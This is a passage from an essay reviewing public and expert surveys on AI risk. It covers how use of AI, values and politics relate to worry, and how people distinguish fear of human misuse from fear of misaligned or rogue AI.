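The 0.26 figure could be too low, because controlling for values can hide part of the effect of using ChatGPT. The precaution statement was specifically about AI, so using AI might change people's answers to it. Suppose a nurse tries ChatGPT, finds it harmless, and stops believing that scientists must foresee every problem. In the model, her lower concern would be attributed to her weaker belief in precaution, although using ChatGPT caused both. The figure could also be too high, because the survey didn't measure everything that leads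 people to try ChatGPT. Palm's team published only the full model, so we can't tell how large the gap was before they controlled for values.

Conscious robots are the closest item on Palm's list to a catastrophe. Two polls that asked about extinction found *more* worry among people who were familiar with AI. When YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a late 2024 survey of 1,110 American adults in which 36% of all respondents, and 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, were concerned about AI ending the human race.

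Neither poll compared people with similar values. In YouGov's poll, people who never used AI were also less concerned about some of the other threats, so they probably differed from users in ways unrelated to AI. Frequent users may also have seen arguments about extinction more often. Some respondents also choose strong answers to every question, and would report both heavy use and great concern. Still, a 26-point gap in this direction is hard to reconcile with the idea that using AI makes people less worried about the worst outcomes. The gap also conflicts with Anthropic's finding that the heaviest users were less worried than the public about AI going rogue.

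### Values, benefits and regulation

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, measured values in more detail. In spring 2021 they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 online master's students, most of them technology workers, who had just taken an AI course. They scored everyone on individualism and egalitarianism, much as Kahan's surveys had, and on general aversion to risk and distrust of new technology.

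Without these values, their model explained 11% of the variation in whether the public expected AI to benefit society and 8% in whether people wanted the government to regulate it. Adding the values raised these figures to 26% and 20%. Part of the improvement is circular, because distrust of technology was measured partly by agreement with the statement "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", which is close to an opinion about AI.

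In 2021, individualists were more supportive of using AI, and people who distrusted technology were less supportive, as one might expect. But egalitarians and people who disliked risk were also more supportive. Both groups tend to be wary of other new technologies, and egalitarians tend to fear nuclear power. The researchers suggest that egalitarians may have expected automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. For example, an egalitarian who knows that some landlords reject tenants because of their surnames might hope that software would treat applicants equally.

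People who expected AI to benefit them or society were much more willing to see it used, but this expectation made little difference to whether they wanted anyone to manage or regulate it. A diabetic who hopes AI will improve her treatment, for example, has good reason to want it in hospitals and to want somebody to check that it works. This may help explain why Anthropic's heaviest users wanted government involvement about as much as everyone else did.

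Opposition to regulating AI doesn't reliably show that people are unworried about it. Older and more conservative people in O'Shaughnessy's survey were less keen on AI but also less keen on having the government regulate it. Their view of government seems to have mattered more than their view of AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in many countries, across different political and economic systems, strongly favour regulation and tend to put safety before innovation.

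The students were 1.17 points more supportive of using AI than the public on a five-point scale, but almost equally supportive of government regulation. Their enthusiasm can't all be attributed to the course, because they were also younger, richer, less distrustful of technology and less averse to risk, and 81% were men. The researchers had too few students to run the full model on their answers. They also asked the public how familiar they were with AI, but left those answers out of the main model, so it can't show what familiarity explains beyond values.

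### Liberals become more worried than conservatives

Political differences over AI can change direction within a few years. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) reports five survey experiments in which conservatives were less comfortable with AI and trusted it less, apparently because they saw more risk in it. In O'Shaughnessy's survey, conducted the same year, liberals tended to expect more benefit from AI.

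By 2026, liberals were more worried than conservatives, at least about extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

Conservatives' views may have shifted and then shifted back between 2023 and 2026. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 Americans YouGov (2023) surveyed were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. In the late-2024 survey that MarketingProfs describes, 36% were. The samples may not be fully comparable, but concern could have fallen on both sides before rising again, and a comparison of 2023 with 2026 would miss this.

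Until recently, surveys found little political division over AI. In Palm's models, party had no significant link with concern, although the models would not have shown any difference that came from values. Travis M. found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern in October 2025. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, but that their views of AI scientists were less political. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) still describes AI as not polarised, though it reports partisan differences in trust in scientists.

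In September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* found that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. This partisan gap may be new, or it may appear mainly when pollsters ask about serious danger.

Greater knowledge of AI is unlikely to explain why concern rose only among liberals. Conservatives also had three more years to use chatbots and read about them, so any general effect of knowledge should have affected them too. Liberals may have heard more about particular events, such as the OpenAI model's escape that alarmed conservatives in Engagious's focus groups. If outlets with liberal audiences covered such incidents more, knowledge would be part of the explanation, but people's politics would have determined who acquired it.

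Cues from politicians could produce a fast, one-sided change, because people without a firm opinion on AI may adopt that of a leader they trust. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow existing political divides, which politicians could easily exploit. If cues caused the change in fear of extinction, it should be largest among people who follow politics closely, but we can't tell from YouGov's two pairs of percentages whether it was.

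Liberals may also have lost confidence in the people who would have to prevent a catastrophe. Republicans won the presidency in November 2024, and Gottfried and colleagues found that by 2026 Democrats had much less confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. A liberal who no longer trusts the government to stop a dangerous system should think a catastrophe more likely, even if her opinion of the technology hasn't changed. Distrust of AI companies could have a similar effect if liberals now see them as allies of their opponents, but that is more speculative.

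Age probably explains only a little of the difference between liberals and conservatives in how concern has changed. Liberals tend to be younger, and in Pew's data, general concern about AI has risen among young adults since 2023 but fallen among people aged 50 to 64. Suppose that 30% of liberals are under 30, 35% are 30 to 49, 18% are 50 to 64 and 17% are older, and that the shares for conservatives are 12%, 28%, 28% and 32%. If concern had changed only with age, the change among liberals would be about 4 points higher than among conservatives, but the difference in YouGov's figures is 20 points.

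Finally, liberals may feel more pessimistic about everything while their opponents are in power. If their fear of nuclear war rose as much over the same years, the change would have little to do with AI.

Politics may now predict fear of extinction better than work experience does. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. The figure was 43% among people who had ever worked in the technology industry and 41% among all adults. But many people in that industry are accountants or salespeople and know no more than others about how AI works.

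### Trust that goes with more attention to risk

*Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), a survey of 10,294 adults across China, suggests that whether trust makes people less worried depends on the kind of trust. The researchers interviewed participants face to face between October 2024 and February 2025. They distinguished a general readiness to trust automated technology from three specific beliefs about it: that it is competent, that it means well, and that it keeps to principles such as honesty and fairness.

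People who believed that automated systems mean well saw less risk in AI (coefficient −0.20), while the other two beliefs made no clear difference. But people who were more ready to trust in general saw slightly more risk (0.07) when the other kinds of trust and self-rated AI literacy were held equal. People who rated their own AI literacy higher also saw more risk (0.17) and considerably more benefit (0.40).

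The researchers call this combination "vigilant trust". They suggest that people who are open to a technology pay more attention to it and so notice both its advantages and its dangers. For example, a commuter who is happy to take driverless taxis may read a lot about them, including reports of crashes. In fact, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more willing to accept it.

The pattern could also arise because some respondents tend to agree with most statements. People rated the risks by how far they agreed with a list of them, so these respondents would appear trusting, knowledgeable and worried at once. This can't be the whole explanation, because belief in good intentions went with lower perceived risk. The main analysis also excluded more than a third of the sample because they answered "do not know" to key questions, and these were probably the people least familiar with AI.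 The survey shows that trust and worry can coexist, but the risks it covered included job losses, invasions of privacy and biased algorithms, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of catastrophic risk.

### Does knowledge widen the gap between worldviews?

Cultural cognition predicts a link between values and fear. It also predicts that if AI becomes a matter of group loyalty, knowledge will widen the gap between worldviews, as Kahan and colleagues found for climate change. The invented figures below compare this prediction with the deficit model's, using the share of people who worry about an AI catastrophe.

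| | Know little | Know a lot (deficit model) | Know a lot (cultural cognition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 35% | 35% |
| Average | 50% | 40% | 50% |

In the last column, a researcher who ignored politics would conclude that knowledge has no link with worry, although it goes with 10 points more worry among liberals and 10 points less among conservatives. To avoid this mistake, she could fit an equation of the form

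worry = a + b × knowledge + c × liberal + d × knowledge × liberal

where "knowledge" is 1 for people who know a lot and "liberal" is 1 for liberals, and both are otherwise 0. In this example *a* is 45, *b* is −10 and *c* is 10 under both theories. The theories differ only in *d*, which is 0 under the deficit model and 20 under cultural cognition. Statisticians call *d* an interaction.

Disagreements about AI catastrophe may have little to do with values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and cause and effect. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how quickly AI will become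 powerful and whether people could recover from its failures. The two camps that Field found among AI experts, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, also differ over what AI will be like.

This doesn't refute cultural cognition, because values can influence forecasts too. Someone who dislikes government control might find reasons to believe that AI companies will fix any problem in time, and then argue only from forecasts. Guests also left 42% of their value judgements unstated, so the researchers had to infer them. Koçak's team studied the arguments people gave, which may differ from their actual reasons for their opinions.

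No study seems to have directly tested whether knowledge widens the gap between worldviews on catastrophic AI risk. Biały and colleagues found that few studies had examined political orientation and that the evidence on AI literacy was mixed. Neither O'Shaughnessy's main analysis nor Palm's models included interactions. Palm's team cite a study by Yang and others in which the link between trust and support for AI differed with political ideology, but that interaction involves trust instead of knowledge.

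A good test would need a factual quiz, a measure of worldview and a question about catastrophe. It would also need about 400 people in each group, almost as many as Travis M. surveyed in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Kahan's team found for climate change. O'Shaughnessy's sample was large enough, and its data on values and self-rated familiarity could support a partial test, but only of attitudes to using and regulating AI.

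The result could also depend on the year of the survey. In 2023 liberals and conservatives worried about extinction almost equally, so well-informed people had little reason to think that their political side expected either opinion of them. If the gap that YouGov found in 2026 lasts, they may soon have a reason to think so.

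## Judgements of misuse compared with judgements of misalignment

YouGov's questions about AI ending the human race don't specify who or what would be responsible. Someone who fears misuse, such as terrorists using AI to engineer a virus, can give the same answer as someone who fears misalignment, such as a machine that nobody can switch off. If using AI makes people more afraid of one and less afraid of the other, their answers to a question that covers both could stay the same.

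### Which danger worries people more

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September after public warnings about rogue AI agents, asked Americans whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. More people chose humans (52%) than agents (33%), while 12% gave no opinion and 2% said that neither would harm humanity.

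In the same poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but not all of them mainly feared a rogue AI. Only 47% chose agents, gave no opinion or expected no harm, so at least 26% were concerned about human survival but worried more about people than about agents.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, commented that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. The question can't show that, because it measures how many people put each danger first, not how much more it worries them than the other. Suppose everyone who chose humans would rate that danger 8 out of 10 and rogue agents 7, and everyone who chose agents would do the reverse. The average ratings would then be nearly equal, at 7.6 for misuse and 7.4 for rogue agents.

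A poll from the same month suggests that fear of rogue AI is common, even though it usually ranks second to fear of human misuse. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Many of them would presumably have chosen human misuse if Quinnipiac had made them pick between the two.

Anthropic found that criminal use, surveillance and terrorism each worried more people than AI "going rogue". Only job loss, dependency and misinformation worried a majority, and every harm on the list worried at least a quarter of respondents, so each of these gaps was at most about 25 percentage points.

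This ranking also compares rogue AI with criminal use, which people may not think of as catastrophic. A man who worries that someone will clone his voice and ask his mother for money is worried about criminal use, but he may never have thought about mass death. Terrorism is a fairer comparison with rogue AI. Anthropic points out that the most common fears all have a precedent in some earlier technology. This probably explains part of the ranking, since everyone has heard of fraud and terrorism but until recently people had seen rogue machines only in films.

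People also tend to mention misuse without prompting. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on polling of more than 10,000 Americans, the main reasons people gave in their own words for thinking AI is unsafe were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can use it maliciously, and that it isn't subject to enough control and regulation. The last reason could include a fear of misalignment, but it could equally mean that people want governments to control AI companies.

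### Eighteen dangers, rated twice

The public could be very worried about misuse because they think it is likely or because they think it would be terrible. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues measured these two beliefs separately in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. In October 2023, they asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters to rate 18 scenarios, using one slider from 0 to 100% for how likely each was in the next decade or two and another from "negligible" to "catastrophic" for how much impact it would have.

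Both groups thought existential risks were much less likely than economic or ethical ones, such as job losses or the erosion of privacy, but would have a much greater impact. A voter with roughly this view might give a major cyberattack an 80% chance and a moderate impact, and human extinction a 5% chance and a catastrophic impact.

Voters gave higher ratings than experts overall on both the damage and likelihood sliders. Relative to other risks, voters rated misuse as more damaging and more likely than experts did. They also rated existential risks as more likely. The estimated gap between voters and experts on likelihood was about twice as large for existential risks (0.66) as for misuse (0.32), but the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the difference.

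The impact ratings are less useful for comparing the two fears. The survey asked how much impact human extinction would have on society, and nearly anyone who takes that question seriously will give the highest rating. Experts and voters therefore had much less room to disagree about extinction than about a terrorist attack.

A bigger problem is that none of the survey's seven classes of risk cleanly measures misalignment. The table shows the scenarios closest to violent misuse of AI or to AI acting against people.

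| Scenario | Class in the survey | Who or what causes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI to create a biological or chemical weapon | Misuse | Terrorists |
| Terrorists attack civilians with autonomous AI weapons | Misuse | Terrorists |
| AI enables major cyberattacks on civilian targets | Misuse | Unclear |
| AI takes over from governments and rules in a way most people reject | Existential | AI, probably misaligned |
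| AI causes civilisation to collapse, for example because people lose control of the food supply | Existential | Perhaps only dependence on automation |
| AI leads to human extinction | Existential | Not stated |

The takeover scenario is the closest to misalignment, although a dictator could have designed the system to rule that way. The extinction question would cover extinction caused by a virus that terrorists made with AI's help. The cyberattack question belongs to the misuse class, but in its example AI infiltrates computer systems "to execute destructive plans", and it is unclear whose plans they are. Voters who rated existential risks as more likely than experts did may have been thinking of rogue AI, of terrorists or of no specific cause.

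People's answers suggest that they distinguish misuse from misalignment to some extent. Voters who expected a great impact from a terrorist attack with biological or chemical weapons tended to expect the same of one with AI weapons (a correlation of 0.71). Their impact ratings for an AI takeover correlated with those for the collapse of civilisation (0.74) and extinction (0.66). The experts' ratings formed the same two clusters. When judging likelihood, however, voters linked misuse to geopolitical conflict and geopolitical conflict to catastrophe, whereas experts mostly treated the risks as independent. A voter may imagine a single chain of events in which an AI-assisted attack starts a war and the war ends civilisation, in which case it makes little sense to ask whether misuse or catastrophe worries them more.

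Only 1.5% of the 8,000 researchers Gruetzemacher's team emailed took part, which gave a sample of 120 experts. The survey also predates the AI agents that have since made the news. It is therefore better evidence of how people distinguish between these dangers than of how afraid they are today.

### How specialists rank the two

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They rated misalignment, which the survey called "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", separately from "weapons and cyberattacks", which covers harm that people do with AI. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

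| | Weapons and cyberattacks | AI pursuing its own goals |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe within five years, with no new safeguards | 21% | About 17% |
| The same, with affordable safeguards | 12% | 9% |
| Experts who claimed relevant expertise | 84 | 125 |

Weapons and cyberattacks were among the five most severe risks, and misalignment was not. But the ranking averaged severity across all possible outcomes, from negligible to catastrophic. False information made the top five even though experts gave it a lower chance of catastrophe (12.8%) than misalignment, apparently because they thought it was more likely to cause moderate harm.

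The gap between 21% and 17% is also small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. Because experts rated severity only in their own fields, the two estimates come from partly different people, and weapons specialists may be especially worried about weapons. Experts also chose their three top concerns from the whole list, which avoids this problem. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and misalignment got at most 21.6%.

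The five-year time limit gave experts a reason to rank misuse above misalignment, because a terrorist could use an AI system that already exists, while many accounts of a misaligned takeover require a much more capable one. An expert could reasonably have ranked misuse first for the next five years even if they thought misalignment was the greater danger over fifty.

Still, both experts and the public are more concerned about terrorists misusing AI than about rogue AI. These experts study AI risks for a living, so their agreement with the public suggests that this ranking doesn't simply come from knowing little about AI, as the deficit model might imply.

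### Expertise may push the fears apart

The clearest sign that familiarity affects judgements of misuse and loss of control differently comes from the German survey by Brauner and colleagues. On a scale from −100 to +100, academic AI experts rated criminal misuse of AI 23 points more likely than the public did, but rated humans losing control of AI 42 points less likely.

The public's tendency to choose answers near the middle could explain part of this pattern, but not all of it, because the public's average for loss of control was above the midpoint.

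Gruetzemacher's experts thought misuse less likely than voters did, which seems to contradict Brauner's results, but the two surveys asked about very different kinds of misuse. Brauner's statement that "criminals misuse AI" is true if even one swindler has used a cloned voice, and experts know that this has already happened. Gruetzemacher's scenarios were deadly terrorist attacks and major cyberattacks. Expertise may make people more certain that AI is used for ordinary crime, but more doubtful that it will be used for attacks on that scale.

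Because of the selection effect, experts could also be less worried than the public about misalignment but no less worried about misuse, even if studying AI had no effect on either fear. A student who expects AI systems to escape human control may avoid a career in AI, but one who fears only that criminals will use AI has little reason to.

Familiarity with risk arguments may have the opposite effect. In Field's survey, experts who knew terms such as "scalable oversight" were less likely to think that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. "Scalable oversight" and "instrumental convergence" both come from writing about misalignment. An expert on how terrorists obtain viruses might know neither term and still be very worried about misuse. The finding therefore doesn't show whether people who have read about misalignment worry more about all AI catastrophes or only about those caused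 by misalignment.

### Comparing users with non-users

Fears of misuse and misalignment were both lower among Anthropic's heaviest users than among the public. The company did not publish the size of each gap, and comparing the gaps would be hard anyway because the two fears start from different levels, as the invented figures below show.

| | Non-users | Users | Difference in points | Difference as a share |
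|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about criminal use | 48% | 36% | 12 | A quarter |
| Worry about rogue AI | 32% | 24% | 8 | A quarter |

A researcher who subtracted the percentages would conclude that using AI reduces fear of misuse more than fear of misalignment, but one who divided them would conclude that it reduces both equally. Researchers would need to choose the measure before seeing the results to avoid picking whichever gave the more interesting conclusion.

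Comparing two fears in the same person helps rule out some explanations for differences between users and non-users of AI. Many of the traits that distinguish the two groups should affect both fears. An optimistic early adopter probably worries less about both terrorists misusing AI and rogue AI, and someone who ticks few boxes on questionnaires will tick few for either. If users differed from non-users much more on one fear than on the other, these general traits would be a poor explanation. However, a trait that affects only one fear could still mislead the researcher. For example, people who love science fiction may be quick to try chatbots and also quick to imagine AI turning against humans.

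Existing studies that test people's knowledge of AI can't separate fear of misuse from fear of misalignment. Tully and colleagues asked about four fears, none of them about misuse. The results of Hou and colleagues' experiment with neutral articles weakly suggest that learning how chatbots work might increase fear of misalignment, while learning about another kind of AI might not.

### Why using AI might separate the fears

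There are several plausible hypotheses about how using AI would affect people's fear of misuse and their fear of misalignment. They predict different effects, and nobody has fully tested any of them.

| What a user may notice | Fear of misuse | Fear of misalignment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do things a criminal would find useful | Rises | No change | No direct test |
| A chatbot reliably does what people ask | No change | Falls | Indirect, from an experiment that named no cause of harm |
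| An agent acts without asking | No change | Rises | A small study of trust, not fear |
| A chatbot seems to have a mind | No change | Rises, unless the mind seems friendly | A link with use, but not with fear |

Using a chatbot for an ordinary task can show people how a criminal could use it. A landlord who has one translate a letter into flawless Polish may realise that a swindler in another country could use it to write to her parents just as fluently. This is a good reason to worry more about fraud, but it shows much less about catastrophic misuse. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot how to make a virus more contagious. Someone who asked out of curiosity and was refused might be relieved that the safeguards worked or alarmed that the system might have been able to answer.

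A chatbot that reliably does what people ask may make rogue AI seem unlikely, but it gives them no reason to fear misuse less. If use affects people this way, the 52% to 33% split that Quinnipiac found should be wider among daily chatbot users than among people who never use them.

The share of participants who thought AI a serious threat to humanity fell in Haslberger's experiment, which would fit this explanation if they were thinking of rogue AI. The fall fits the affect heuristic equally well, but if that were the cause, fears of misuse and misalignment should fall together. Anthropic's heaviest users worried less about every harm, which fits the affect heuristic better, although a selection effect could also produce this result.

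An agent that acts without being asked might make rogue AI seem closer, though Pochampally and colleagues' study of trust couldn't test this. Agents could also increase fear of misuse, because a thief could use them to carry out tasks too. So if a study found that people who use agents worry more than people who use only chatbots, that wouldn't by itself show that they had become afraid of misalignment.

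### Seeing a mind in the machine

Some evidence suggests that frequent users are more likely to see a mind in AI. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 Americans and found that most saw at least some possibility that a chatbot such as ChatGPT has experiences. People who used it more often tended to be more open to this possibility. This could raise fear of misalignment, since an AI with a mind might have its own goals.

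That argument depends on several links, and the survey tested only one. Even the link between using a chatbot and seeing a mind in it is a correlation. People who already sense a mind in a chatbot may use it more often because they enjoy talking to it.

Having experiences is also different from having aims. A newborn baby feels hunger and cold but can't plan, and a chess program tries to win but presumably feels nothing. The danger in misalignment comes from what a system pursues and how capable it is, whether or not it feels anything. So a user who concludes that a chatbot has feelings has learned little about the risk, though he may still become more afraid.

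A user may also become less afraid of AI. If he believes that his chatbot is fond of him, he might find it hard to imagine AI wanting to hurt people. If some users come to see AI as a friend and others as a rival, the average effect on fear could be close to zero even though many of them have changed their minds.

Hou and colleagues found that describing AI in human terms made little difference to people's opinions, which is some evidence against the idea that seeing AI as humanlike causes much fear. But reading an article that uses words like "understands" is a weak substitute for months of conversation with an AI that remembers personal details. A better test would follow new users for a year and ask them several times whether AI has feelings, whether it has aims, and how likely it is to turn against people. If attributing a mind to AI causes the fear, that attribution should rise before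 the fear does.

### Questions that mix the causes

Survey wording can make people seem afraid of misalignment when they have something else in mind. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which about 8 in 10 Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Taken literally, this has nothing to do with misuse, because a terrorist's AI is under human control. Some respondents may have wanted a human to decide whether they get a loan or keep their job, even though their answer sounds like a demand for protection against rogue AI. About as many people wanted the government to protect workers.

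In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes. Strictly speaking, the word "unintended" rules out deliberate attacks but includes both misalignment and accidents. If a hospital program misreads a scan because of a faulty camera, the outcome is unintended, but the program isn't pursuing any aim of its own. Rutgers found that 59% wanted strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks, without specifying which risks.

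Some surveys describe both misuse and misalignment before asking for an opinion. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents that AI could help bad actors take down energy grids or seize control of weapons systems, and then that some experts fear highly autonomous AI could become uncontrollable. It also presented the views of experts who disagree. This is a sensible way to help people consider a policy, but either danger could persuade someone to support regulation, so researchers can't tell from her answer which one matters to her.

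The experts' survey has a similar category, "dangerous capabilities", which covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and malfunctions. It was the survey's most severe risk, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe. The researchers acknowledge that an AI helping to make a bioweapon could plausibly belong both in this category and under weapons. Whichever of misuse and misalignment included "dangerous capabilities" would rank above the other.

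Mixed questions can hide a difference between users and non-users or create one. In the invented examples below, everyone answers a vague question about "the threat from AI", which some people take to mean misuse and the rest take to mean rogue AI.

| | Worry about misuse | Worry about rogue AI | Take the question to be about misuse | Say they worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A: users | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
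| Example A: non-users | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Example B: users | 60% | 40% | 80% | 56% |
| Example B: non-users | 60% | 40% | 20% | 44% |

In example A, users are more afraid of misuse and less afraid of rogue AI, but the vague question shows no difference. In example B, users and non-users have identical fears, yet the question shows a gap of 12 points because users think of criminals and non-users think of robots. (The calculation assumes that how people understand the question is unrelated to how worried they are.)

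Frequent users were more worried than other people in YouGov's poll but less worried in Anthropic's. The different samples and answer scales seem at least as likely to explain this as a different understanding of the question. Frequent users may have taken YouGov's question to be about misuse, but Anthropic's heaviest users were also less worried about terrorism and criminal use. That interpretation would therefore reconcile the two surveys only if YouGov's frequent users had in mind some form of misuse that Anthropic's list didn't cover.

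Judgements of misuse and misalignment would be easier to compare if the questions described the same harm. A researcher could ask how likely it is that, by 2040, terrorists use AI to release a virus that kills a million people, and how likely it is that, by the same year, an AI system releases such a virus against the wishes of everyone who built or used it. The weapon, death toll and deadline would be the same, so any difference in the answers would have to come from whether terrorists or the AI system was responsible. To keep one answer from influencing the other, she could put each question to a randomly chosen half of her sample, with enough daily AI users and non-users in each half to compare them. She should also ask which AI systems people use, because they may learn something from an agent that runs errands unsupervised that they would not learn from a chatbot.
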